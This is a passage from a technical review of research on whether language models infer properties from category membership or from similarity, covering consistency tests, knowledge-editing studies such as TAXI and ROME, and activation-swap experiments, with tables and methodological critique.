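Later models can still give different answers when asked about the same link in different ways. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, about a link. One measures how likely the model is to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The other asks "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Half of the links tested were false.

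The two scores had a correlation of 0.76 over all pairs, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Much of this correlation arises because both scores tend to be higher for true pairs than for false ones. The correlation was 0.55 among the true pairs alone and 0.45 among the false ones.

A model's yes-or-no answer can differ from its continuation probabilities without contradicting them. Gemma answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a continuation, which is reasonable when "dog" is the obvious answer. The olive results are a clearer contradiction, because "fruit" was the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

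Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues then trained the model to rank pairs in the same order under both questions. The correlation rose to 0.94, but the model's yes/no answers became slightly worse at separating true pairs from false ones. They scored a random true pair above a random false one 93.5% of the time, down from 97% before training. A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate if it changes its better answers to match its worse ones.

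The kind of category also matters. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Llama models had to choose the category that fitted ten Italian examples. They were almost perfect for animals, kitchen items and vehicles, but did poorly on furnishings, hobbies and stationery. The paper suggests that models learn categories more easily when people write about them as facts, as in "a lion is a mammal", than when they belong to everyday common sense. The inheritance items in COMPS are all about animals, so they may test models where the membership link is most reliable.

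## Whether a fact taught about a category reaches its members

To test whether a language model applies a new fact about birds to robins, an experimenter gives it the fact without stating that robins are birds, so the model has to make that link. The experimenter can put the fact in the text the model reads, or add it to the model through training or a direct change to its parameters. Models have mostly done better when the fact is in the text.

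### A rule stated in the text

In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) asked the masked language model RoBERTa whether a whale has a belly button, and it answered incorrectly. It answered correctly when they added the statement that mammals have belly buttons, without adding that whales are mammals.

RoBERTa had some help, because Talmor and colleagues had trained it on 30,906 automatically generated examples of such inferences. In each example, the model reads a list of statements and labels a final sentence, such as "A whale has a belly button", as true or false. The full list for this sentence would contain:

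- the rule that mammals have belly buttons
- the membership link, that whales are mammals
- a contrasting rule, that fish do not have belly buttons
- a contrasting link, that whales are not fish
- two less relevant statements, one of them about whales

The false sentences use the same kind of material, such as "A salmon has a belly button," which is false because salmon are fish. Half of the training examples left out both statements about membership. A model trained without such examples learned to answer "false" whenever the link it needed was missing. The 1,289 test examples shared no subjects or objects with the training examples, so the model had to already know the links they required.

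The table compares RoBERTa with two alternatives. One is RoBERTa trained instead to answer yes/no questions about everyday facts and to reason from rules given in full. The other is ESIM, a simpler network that uses fixed word vectors and has no language-model training.

| What the text contains | RoBERTa, trained on this task | RoBERTa, trained on two other tasks | ESIM, trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
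| Neither the rule nor the link | 65.2% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| The rule only | 88.8% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| The rule and the link | 99.7% | 98.4% | 79.8% |

RoBERTa already knew some of the answers, since guessing would give 50%. Adding the rule raised its accuracy by about 24 points. It could infer little from the list of statements alone, since its accuracy was only 55.6% when a meaningless word such as "foltopia" replaced the subject of the final sentence. The version trained on two other tasks also improved by about 14 points, although neither task involved combining a stated rule with a remembered link. The ability therefore doesn't come entirely from practice on the test format.

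ESIM's score of 76.1% is a reason for caution. The text contains one rule about mammals and an opposite one about fish, so a model can often succeed just by judging whether "mammal" or "fish" is closer to "whale".

### Following from the model's own beliefs

Talmor and colleagues also measured what RoBERTa believed about membership. Without giving it any other statements, they asked whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish, and compared the answers with its performance on the property. They repeated this with invented properties, such as being a "group-1", about which the model could have no prior opinion. (The invented set also included rules about parts and sizes, so it is only partly a test of inheritance.)

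| The model's beliefs about the links | Accuracy, real properties | Accuracy, invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Some wrong | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| All wrong | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| All items | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| All items, after stating the links it had wrong | 98.3% | 94.1% |

The very low scores in the third row are a sign of self-consistency, since a perfectly coherent model would score 0% there. By comparison, when models in the original COMPS study got the base answer wrong, they got 41% of the items with a single invented animal right.

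The 13% probably comes from few items. Talmor and colleagues report that 17% of the beliefs needed correcting. If that means 17% of all links, and each item has two, the published scores imply that both links were wrong in only about 3% of the items, or roughly 40. The larger improvement from stating the missing links is better evidence that most of the errors occurred because the model had not learned the links.

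These results show that the model's answer about a property depends on its answer about category membership. They do not show how the model produces the membership answer, which may itself depend on similarity.

### Learning from a general statement

In *Leap-of-Thought*, the model's input includes the rule. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, asked whether masked models also make such inferences during pre-training, their initial training on large amounts of text. A model that made them would learn something about robins from reading that birds can fly.

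They trained a version of BERT from scratch for a million steps and saved a copy every 50,000. They then gave each copy one extra training step on a batch of text in which they had replaced 20 sentences with premises such as "Birds can fly", and measured how much this raised the probability of "fly" in "Robins can ___". For comparison, they also measured the rise for a property of a neighbouring category, such as "swim", which is a property of fish. The 711 test items came from *Leap-of-Thought*, and each appeared in five separate batches for every copy.

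In the last part of pre-training, "fly" and "swim" rose equally. If BERT were learning to make the inference, "fly" should have risen more, and the difference should have grown over pre-training. Throughout the second half of pre-training, the statement about birds also raised "fish" more than "birds" in "Robins are ___". Training on the link itself, "Robins are birds", did not favour the right property either.

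BERT gradually learned the facts about members, but apparently not by inferring them from facts about the category. Porada and colleagues suggest that it learned them from words that occur together. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly.

The test may also have been too weak to detect some inference. Porada and colleagues acknowledge that one training step is very little training. They also note that the comparison words started with lower probabilities, which may partly explain why some of them rose more. When they compared changes in rank instead, they saw no clear difference between the right and wrong properties. It therefore seems safer to conclude that the right property had no advantage than that BERT learned the opposite of what it was trained on. A property that BERT's earlier training had not already linked to robins would make a better test.

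After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), the same BERT got 89% right on *Leap-of-Thought* when the text gave the rule but not the link. In their 2021 preprint, Porada and colleagues report that this score kept rising during pre-training, whereas the score when the text gave both the rule and the link peaked 15% of the way through. BERT evidently kept getting better at supplying links that the text left out, but it did not seem to use them when it learned from a new sentence.

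*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) later reported a similar gap between learning from a prompt and learning from training. Fine-tuning a model on the premises of simple syllogisms raised its accuracy on the conclusions somewhat above chance, but the model did much better when the premises were in its prompt. Performance improved further when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from a prompt, so training on the conclusions as well is apparently one remedy.

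### Moving a member to another category

A knowledge edit changes a model's answers about one fact without retraining the whole model. ROME, a widely used method, slightly alters the weights of one layer so that the layer produces a different output for the subject of that fact. Ideally, an edit also changes the model's answers about everything that follows from the fact and leaves its other answers unchanged.

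In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) edited language models to change the category a member belongs to. If a cobra becomes a dog, for example, it should bark and play fetch. They wrote 976 such edits for 164 members of 41 categories, which include animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. Each edit states only the new category, and multiple-choice questions then test whether the model also applies that category's properties to the member.

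Powell and colleagues edited the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by fine-tuning, by ROME and by an "in-context" edit, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before the question. They also gave 19 people the same instruction and collected 1,900 answers.

| | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context edit | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
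| Names the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Right on properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Right on properties that should stay the same | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model almost always named the new category, but it did no better than chance (roughly 25%) on the properties that should have changed with it. ROME and the in-context edit did better, but people were nearly twice as accurate.

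The in-context edit is a useful control because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Even with the new link in its prompt, the model got fewer than half of the changed properties right. Most of the gap between ROME and people therefore need not come from how ROME alters the weights.

ROME also failed to establish the new category in 22% of cases. If the model gave its original answers in those cases, its accuracy after successful edits was about 51% ((43 − 0.22 × 14) / 0.78 ≈ 51), slightly better than with the in-context edit. Llama 2 seems to have been poor at drawing these conclusions with either method, and a larger or newer model might do better with both.

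ROME had a slightly greater effect on rare members, such as the Pekingese, than on common ones, such as the Labrador. It got 45% of the changed properties right for rare members and 40% for common ones. This could be because the model stores facts about each member separately, since it has probably read more facts about Labradors that would have to change. The difference is small, though, and a property that changes after an edit doesn't prove that the model uses a membership link. The edit may make the model's representation of a cobra more like its representation of a dog, and that similarity would be enough for the model to say that cobras bark.

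### Changing the definition of a category

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, changed the category's definition instead of the link. They gave each of 452 concepts the definition of another, so that a "military person", for example, became someone who rides in horse races. They then tested whether the model still placed a known member in the category. A model that relied on the new definition should no longer classify a general as a military person.

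The table gives the results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B when the two concepts came from the same broad group. In the last row, the new definition appears in the prompt and the weights stay the same. MEMIT is a version of ROME that changes several layers.

| Method | Accuracy on the new definition | Accuracy with reworded prompts | Memberships changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 90% | 0.7% |
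| ROME | 92% | 71% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| Definition in the prompt | 89% | 87% | 4% |

Swapping definitions between unrelated groups made little difference. With Mistral 7B, no method changed more than 17% of the memberships, and fine-tuning changed none.

The contrast is greatest for fine-tuning. A separate check found that the definition Llama 2 wrote after fine-tuning was closer to the new one than to the original for 366 concepts, yet its answers about the members almost never changed.

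It is not clear that a new definition should have changed the model's answers about membership. The membership question followed two solved examples, one of which classed FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, as a "publisher". This encourages the model to use category names in their ordinary sense and may be why even a definition in the prompt had so little effect. Someone who reads a strange definition of "publisher" might also reasonably decide that the definition is wrong and go on calling publishing houses publishers. Wang, Mao and colleagues do not report how people answer the same questions.

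The measure also counts any change from "yes" to "no" as a success, although an edit that only damaged the model's understanding of "military person" could produce the same change. Asking whether jockeys had become military people would help distinguish a successful edit from this damage, but the test would still concern membership rather than the properties that members inherit.

### Combining an edited fact with a known one

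Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, come closer to the structure of inheritance, although most of their facts are about individual people, places and organisations. Two of their tests require a model to combine an edited fact with one it already knows:

- **The edited fact comes first.** After an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model has to name the profession of Prince's sibling. *TAXI* has the same structure, because the edit changes the link and the property should follow.
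- **The edited fact comes second.** After the same edit, the model has to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. This is like teaching a model a fact about birds and then asking about robins.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Failures are therefore unlikely to come from an unsuccessful edit or missing knowledge. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 XL with three editing methods, including MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the changes.

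| | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact comes first | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| Edited fact comes second | 14% | 38% | 39% |

The order made little difference. If these results carry over to categories, an edit to a category should not be much harder to pass on than an edit to the link.

In one study, stating the new fact in the prompt beat ROME by 29 points for LLaMA 7B across all tests combined. The advantage was much smaller in *TAXI*, so it evidently depends on the kind of question.

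If the model stores facts about a category separately from facts about its members, it should still give its old answers about the members after an edit to the category. Among 200 failures of LLaMA after ROME edits, only about a fifth were old answers. In 45% the model avoided answering, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. Although these failures come from all the tests, not just the two above, they suggest that the edits often disturbed related knowledge without updating it correctly.

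Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested 13 newer models with 1 to 123 billion parameters by editing facts at the top, middle and bottom of hierarchies in biology, economics, physics and history. The edits tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edit was near the top. If changes spread through category membership, an edit to a category should affect only its members, so this pattern fits spreading by similarity better. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise proposes that such side effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations.

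The hierarchies in *KnowledgeSmith* came from GPT-4o and run from broad topics to specific entities. A subtopic of economics does not inherit the properties of economics the way a robin inherits those of birds, so it is hard to say how much of the result concerns inheritance.

### Separate storage or a narrow edit

A change to a category may fail to reach its members because the model stores facts about the members separately, or because the edit changed only how the model completes a sentence such as "The definition of a publisher is".

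Recent methods make edits broader, but their success is consistent with both explanations. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) uses a database of linked facts to generate additional edits for related information, and reports better answers to questions that combine several facts. The additional edits would help a model that stored the facts separately, but they would also make up for a narrow first edit.

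Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, offer what looks like direct evidence that models store a rule separately from its examples. They studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics, such as the formula for the geometric mean. They added noise to the model's representation of the rule's name, then restored the original activity one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. In GPT-J, layers 2–4 mattered most for formulas and verbal descriptions, while layers 13–15 mattered most for numerical examples. Three newer models showed a similar division.

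Wang, Zhao and colleagues then edited the two groups of layers separately, which raised accuracy on numerical examples by an average of 14 points over the best existing method. But the middle layers may be where a model applies a rule to numbers rather than where it stores the examples, and the researchers themselves cite work that connects these layers with computation. Their method also teaches the model the new answers to the examples directly, so the improvement does not show that the new rule carried over to the examples.

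An invented category member could help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a tester changes "birds have feathers" to "birds have scales" in a model, then asks about robins and about a wug, which the text calls a bird. The model has no stored facts about wugs. If it still assigns feathers to the wug, the edit was probably too narrow, provided the model could make this kind of inference before the edit. If it assigns scales to the wug but feathers to robins, it becomes more likely that the model stores facts about robins separately from facts about birds.

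If a ROME edit to "birds" affected the model's answer about the wug but not its answer about robins, the result would not be conclusive. The edit changes a layer's output for the subject it was given, here "birds", and the text about the wug contains the word "bird" while the question about robins does not. The edit might therefore affect the wug through that word alone and have no effect on robins, even if the model normally stores having feathers as a single fact about all birds.

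Familiar properties also pose a problem because, even in Collins and Quillian's network, a fact stored with robins would override one stored with birds. A tester should therefore repeat the experiment with an invented property, for which robins have no competing fact. If the model concluded that robins were daxable but not that they had scales, it would probably have a separate record of robins' feathers. If it concluded neither, stating that robins are birds would show whether the missing link between the two caused the failure, as it usually did in *Leap-of-Thought*.

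To avoid relying on the word "bird", an experimenter could change the category inside the model while it processes "robin". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes a possible method, which adds and subtracts category vectors to change the category that a model predicts for a member. The experimenter could then ask whether a robin has feathers, wings and a beak. If the model now classed the robin as a fish and denied all three properties, its answers would seem to depend on something the properties share. If it still affirmed all three, separate storage would be the better explanation. Similarity could also explain why the model denied all three, since the change may make its whole representation of the robin more fish-like.

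Another experiment would train the model to use membership links without teaching it anything new about birds. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that fine-tuning could teach a model a new way to reach facts it had already stored, and that this extended to subjects absent from the fine-tuning. A tester could edit the fact about birds, train the model to apply facts about vehicles and tools to members of those categories, and then ask about robins again. If the model's answers now gave robins scales, the edit must have stored the new fact in a usable form, and the model had earlier failed to use it. If the answers still gave robins feathers, the result would be less clear, because the training might not have carried over to animals. That result would be easier to interpret in a model trained from scratch on an invented taxonomy, as in *Latent Taxonomies* (2026),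 because the experimenter would know exactly what the training data included about each member.

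## Category membership against similarity, in answers and inside the model

To tell whether a model extends a property by membership or by similarity, a tester needs either atypical members of the category or non-members that resemble it. Psychologists tested people with such cases well before anyone used them to test language models.

### Stereos and penguins

In *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, Sloman (1998) told people that all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium and asked how well this supports the conclusion that all stereos do. The conclusion is certain if stereos are electronic equipment, and people agreed that they are. Yet in five experiments people often failed to apply the rule that members of a category inherit its properties. Their judgements tended to follow the similarity between the category and the member instead, whether the categories were natural kinds,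 manufactured things or social groups. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example that people extend a new property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they accept both as birds.

In Collins and Quillian's hierarchy, this should not happen. Robins and penguins are both one link below birds, and nobody has stored an exception to a property they have only just heard of. The search should therefore find the same fact in the same number of steps. Probability theory gives the same verdict. If all birds have the property, then

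P(penguins have it) ≥ P(penguins are birds)

so somebody who is 99% sure that penguins are birds should be at least 99% sure that penguins have the property.

The effect persisted when Sloman's wording made it clear that the first statement covered every member, which counts against the explanation that people understood it as a default and thought of penguins as likely exceptions. Familiarity could also explain the effect, since most people know more about robins than about penguins. Hampton, in *Category-based Induction*, ruled out familiarity as the reason people extend properties more readily to typical categories, although that work concerns induction in general. It is harder to rule out that people rate how convincing an argument feels, which similarity could affect even if their beliefs about birds form a sound hierarchy.

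Jönsson and Hampton describe a related finding that is less of a problem for a hierarchy, Sloman's "premise specificity effect". People find the inference from all birds to robins stronger than the inference from all animals to robins, although both are logically certain. The inference from animals crosses two links instead of one, so if people sometimes fail to follow a link, they should have more trouble with it. This explanation can't account for a difference between robins and penguins, because both are one link from birds.

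Sloman concluded that people might only be computing similarities, not using a stored taxonomy. His experiments could not fully establish this because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, he never asked about non-members of the category. If only similarity matters, people told that birds have some property should also extend it to bats, perhaps more readily than to penguins. If they refused, category membership would have to play some part.

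### Crossing membership with similarity

Rodriguez and colleagues included non-members in their test of language models. They started with 2,016 pairs of a category and a member from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. The pairs cover 44 categories. Food is the largest, with 291 members, and jewelry is among the smallest, with 15. For each category, they added as many non-members as it had members, for a total of 4,032 pairs. Half of the non-members were the things outside the category most similar to it, and half were the least similar.

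Each pair became a question such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", with an instruction to answer yes or no. The score is

relative probability of "Yes" = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

and a value above 0.5 counts as "Yes". The four models had all been through instruction tuning: Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion.

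The researchers built the set twice, using a different measure of similarity each time. Both represent concepts as vectors and compare their directions.

- **SPoSE** is based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. Its 49 dimensions reflect visual and conceptual properties, such as colour and being alive.
- **Word-sense similarity** is based on how the language model ALBERT represents a word in text when it has one particular sense, so that the bat that flies and the bat used in sport have separate vectors.

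Here are some answers from the larger Gemma model. The garden tools come from the SPoSE set and the sea animals from the word-sense set, so similarities cannot be compared across the two halves.

| Category | Question is about | Member? | Similarity | Relative probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tool | Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Garden tool | Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Garden tool | Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
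| Garden tool | Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Sea animal | Whale | Yes | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Sea animal | Coral | Yes | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sea animal | Aquarium | No | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Sea animal | Rack | No | 0.45 | 0.05 |

By these measures, a spear is more like a garden tool than a hose is, and an aquarium is more like a sea animal than coral is. Gemma still favoured "Yes" more strongly for the hose and the coral, which this kind of similarity cannot explain. But a strict hierarchy cannot explain why Gemma favoured "Yes" less strongly for hoses than for shovels, or why its odds of answering "Yes" for spears were slightly better than even.

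All four models leaned towards "Yes" on average for most groups of members, including those with low similarity. They gave "Yes" a higher probability for similar non-members than for dissimilar ones, but the average was above 0.5 only for Llama 3 on the SPoSE set.

### How accurate the models were

Rodriguez and colleagues define "taxonomic sensitivity" as the share of pairs on which a model favours "Yes" for a member or "No" for a non-member. Guessing would give 0.5. The table also shows a check in which the two properties differ, so the answer should always be "No". An example is asking whether robins have feps because birds are daxable.

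| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity, word-sense / SPoSE | "No" when the properties differ | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.26 / 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.65 |

The check matters because a model could favour "Yes" whenever "birds" and "robins" appear in the same question, regardless of the property. The models mostly did not do this. Replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in both parts of the question, for half of the items, also changed the main score by no more than 0.01.

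The lower scores on the SPoSE set must come from the non-members, since the members are the same in both sets. Non-members make up half of the pairs, so Llama 3's fall from 0.86 to 0.79 means it was about 14 percentage points less accurate on them. These models seem to make more errors on non-members that people find similar to a category than on non-members that are close to it in ALBERT's vectors.

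The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the wording for each model partly by how well it did. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as an error. "Birds are daxable" may be only a generalization that allows exceptions, unlike Sloman's statements, so lower confidence about an atypical member can be reasonable. Nothing in the question implies that bees are not daxable, so "No" is the right answer only if the model interprets the question as "does it follow?". A model that answered "Yes" for bees might be guessing that insects share the property, as people often do in property induction, without classifying bees as birds.

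### Membership hidden in the measure of similarity

The correlations are higher with SPoSE, which suggests that the models' answers follow similarity as people see it. However, SPoSE had vectors only for specific objects, such as crows and sparrows, so Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the birds in the database to get one for "bird". A robin's similarity to "bird" is therefore its similarity to an average that includes the robin.

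The direct effect of this is small. Suppose any two birds have a similarity of 0.7, and a bat has the same similarity to each bird. With 28 birds, the number in the database, a robin's similarity to the average would be about 0.84 and the bat's about 0.83. With 15 birds, the gap would be about 0.02. More importantly, the list of members determines what "bird" means in this measure. People's choices may themselves depend on membership. Given a crow, a sparrow and a ship, somebody may pick the ship because the other two are birds.

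The word-sense measure has a separate vector for the category word and avoids the averaging, but some of its similarity scores are odd. A headlight scores 0.82 for similarity to "vehicle" and a hot-air balloon only 0.59, even though headlights are associated with vehicles more than they resemble them.

The set sizes in a later experiment show how closely each similarity measure follows category membership. Rodriguez and colleagues count a pair as similar if its similarity is above the median for its category. Membership and similarity therefore agree when a member is above the median or a non-member is below it. They agree for 67% of the pairs in the SPoSE set (2,688 of 4,018). In the word-sense set they agree for 51%, about the rate expected if they were unrelated.

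This affects how to interpret the correlations. A model that answered purely by membership would still give answers that correlate with similarity at about 0.43, assuming that the members and similar non-members in the SPoSE set are evenly mixed in similarity and the dissimilar non-members all rank below them. Members would then have an average rank at the 62.5th percentile of similarity, and non-members at the 37.5th. This rough estimate suggests that a good part of the observed correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 could come from membership. The correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 in the word-sense set are lower but probably better evidence that similarity has an effect of its own.

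### Swapping part of the model's activity

Answers alone cannot show whether a model determines category membership and then adjusts for similarity, or uses one quantity that reflects both. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore changed the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer.

They began with a hypothesis about the steps involved. The model determines whether A has the property and whether B is a kind of A, and it answers "Yes" if both are true. The experiment looks for the part of the activations that carries the second of these, using a method called distributed alignment search:

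1. Take a base question whose answer should be "No", such as whether orchids are daxable, given that birds are.
2. Take a source question that differs only in its nouns and whose answer should be "Yes", such as the same question about robins.
3. Run the model on both and record the activations at one layer and one token.
4. Replace part of the base activations with the corresponding part of the source activations, and leave the rest as it was.
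5. Let the model finish the base question. If the replaced part carries the information that B is a kind of A, the model should now answer "Yes" for orchids.

Information about membership may be spread over thousands of units in the network, so the method looks for a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of possible activations. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in that subspace, the swap is

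new activations = base + P(source − base)

A training procedure finds the subspace by adjusting P, but not the model, until the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. Rodriguez and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions and tested on about 1,000 others, with all combinations of members and non-members as base and source. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Swaps with no effect would score about 50%, because the base and the source call for the same answer about half the time.

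### Where the swaps worked

Swaps at the first noun ("birds") had little effect, as expected, because an autoregressive model has not yet processed the second noun at that point and cannot represent whether the pair is a category and its member. Swaps at the last token of the second noun worked much better, around layer 10 of 32 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 of 42 in the larger Gemma. In later layers, swaps worked best at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. Information about the pair therefore seems to form at the second noun and then move to the end of the question.

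The best scores were 0.80 to 0.85 on the SPoSE set and 0.86 to 0.90 on the word-sense set. Because the method involves training, it might create an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works. As a control, the researchers trained the method to produce "chart" in place of "Yes" and "view" in place of "No". A subspace that the model uses to answer the question should do better with the real answers than with these arbitrary words.

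Scores were higher with the real answers than with the arbitrary ones, but not always by much. On the SPoSE set, Rodriguez and colleagues report best scores of 0.83 with the real answers and 0.77 with the arbitrary ones for Mistral, and 0.85 and 0.79 for the larger Gemma. The gap was wider in the other two models. Choosing between "chart" and "view" also requires information about membership, so a high control score does not mean that the activations lack it. The score does mean that the training can connect this information to words the model would never use for it. Some of the success with "Yes" and "No" may therefore come from the training rather than from what the model does on its own.

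### When similarity and membership conflict

The next test used the same trained subspaces but only pairs in which membership and similarity conflict, either members with low similarity or non-members with high similarity. If a subspace encoded only membership, the swaps should have worked as well as before.

| Model | Word-sense, all pairs | Word-sense, conflicting pairs | SPoSE, all pairs | SPoSE, conflicting pairs |
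|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The scores fell by 17 or 18 points on the SPoSE set and by 3 to 5 on the word-sense set. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity appear to be "fundamentally entangled" in the models.

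They also trained new subspaces on pairs where membership and similarity always agreed, so either could predict the right answer. In Mistral, swaps using these subspaces scored up to 0.91 on further pairs of this kind and at most 0.68 on pairs where the two conflicted. The researchers infer that the procedure tends to pick up similarity when either would work. That tendency reflects what is easiest to find in the activations, which may not be what the model uses most.

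For the larger Gemma, the published figures show a much smaller fall on the SPoSE set, from 0.95 to 0.86. This is odd because the subspace trained on all kinds of pairs, which should have separated membership from similarity better, reached only 0.67 on conflicting pairs. If the 0.86 is correct, this model has a subspace that represents membership fairly well even when similarity conflicts with it, and training on all kinds of pairs failed to find it. This single unexplained figure is weak evidence that membership and similarity can be separated.

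### How strong the case for entanglement is

The size of the fall depends heavily on the similarity measure. SPoSE's averaging builds category membership into similarity, so we would not expect any method to separate the two completely. The fall was small with the word-sense measure, under which membership and similarity are almost unrelated across the set. This suggests that most of the entanglement is in SPoSE rather than in the models.

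The opposite reading of the difference is also possible. SPoSE may be nearer to the kind of similarity that the models use, since their answers follow it more closely. A pair like "vehicle" and "headlight" would then hardly be a conflict, because a headlight looks nothing like a vehicle, and the small fall on the word-sense set would show only that these pairs were easy. A version of SPoSE with a separate vector for each category, based on people's direct ratings of how similar a penguin is to a bird, might help decide between the two readings. Leaving each member out of its own category's average would be easier, but it would remove only the small direct effect.

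The models' own errors are a bigger problem, because the score compares the answer after a swap with the true membership of the source pair. Suppose a model wrongly favours "Yes" when asked whether spears are daxable, given that garden tools are. If the experimenter moves its judgement about spears into another question, the model should favour "Yes" there too. The swap has then worked, but it counts as a failure because a spear is not a garden tool.

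Across all pairs, the best intervention scores are within four points of each model's own accuracy. For the larger Gemma, the scores and accuracies match to two decimal places, at 0.90 and 0.85. This strongly suggests that the swaps moved the model's own judgements, including its mistakes. If so, scores should be lower on conflicting pairs simply because the models make more mistakes there.

The published figures do not include each model's accuracy on the conflicting pairs, but they put some limits on it. On the SPoSE set, about two thirds of the pairs agree and one third conflict, so for the larger Gemma

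0.85 = 0.67a + 0.33c

where a is its accuracy on the agreeing pairs and c its accuracy on the conflicting ones. The table shows c for some plausible values of a, with the same calculation for Llama 3, whose overall accuracy was 0.79.

| Assumed accuracy on agreeing pairs | Gemma 2 9B, conflicting pairs | Llama 3 8B, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 57% |
| 95% | 65% | 47% |
| 100% | 55% | 36% |
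| Intervention score on conflicting pairs, for comparison | 67% | 63% |

The models' errors could account for most or all of the fall, depending on the assumption. Rodriguez and colleagues could have checked this by using only pairs the model had answered correctly. They did this in a further experiment, on reversed questions, but they describe no such filter for this one.

Similarity may still affect the models' answers. If they make more mistakes on conflicting pairs, then it does, and the experiment on the activations has located a judgement that similarity has already influenced. But this would mostly repeat what the answers had shown. To establish that membership and similarity are entangled, an experimenter would have to show that every subspace that changes a model's judgement of membership also changes its judgement of similarity. The experimenter could train one subspace for each,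 swap only the membership subspace, and test whether the model's similarity ratings stay the same.

Some of the apparent mistakes may also be faults in the database. It counts hoses as garden tools and coral as a sea animal, and one of its categories is "breakfast". Whether something is a breakfast depends on when people eat it, so it is unclear whether anything should inherit properties from that category. As with the property lists in COMPS, choosing the most similar things outside a category also tends to select actual members that the database has missed. Such doubtful cases will be more common among the conflicting pairs.

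### Reversing the question

Category membership runs in one direction, whereas the two similarity scores are the same in either order. Reversing the nouns therefore gives a different kind of test, in which the model is asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are, and the conclusion no longer follows.

Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often a model changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" when they reversed a category and its member. The smaller Gemma did so for 24% of the pairs, Mistral for 37%, Llama 3 for 38% and the larger Gemma for 49%. Many of the "Yes" answers to the original questions may therefore have depended on the two concepts being related, regardless of which was more general. A "Yes" to the reversed question could also be a reasonable guess, because people often generalise from robins to birds, and "is it true" does not have to mean "is it certain".

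Two models looked better when judged by their activations. The researchers took swaps that had correctly changed a "No" to a "Yes" on questions in the usual direction and applied them to reversed questions. If the swapped part encoded only that the two things were related, the answer should have changed to "Yes" again.

| Model | Changed to "Yes", swap at the second noun | Changed to "Yes", swap at the end of the question |
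|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 71% / 77% | 77% / 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 29% | 31% / 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% / 16% | 52% / 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% / 7% | 57% / 39% |

(The first figure in each cell is for the word-sense set, the second for SPoSE.)

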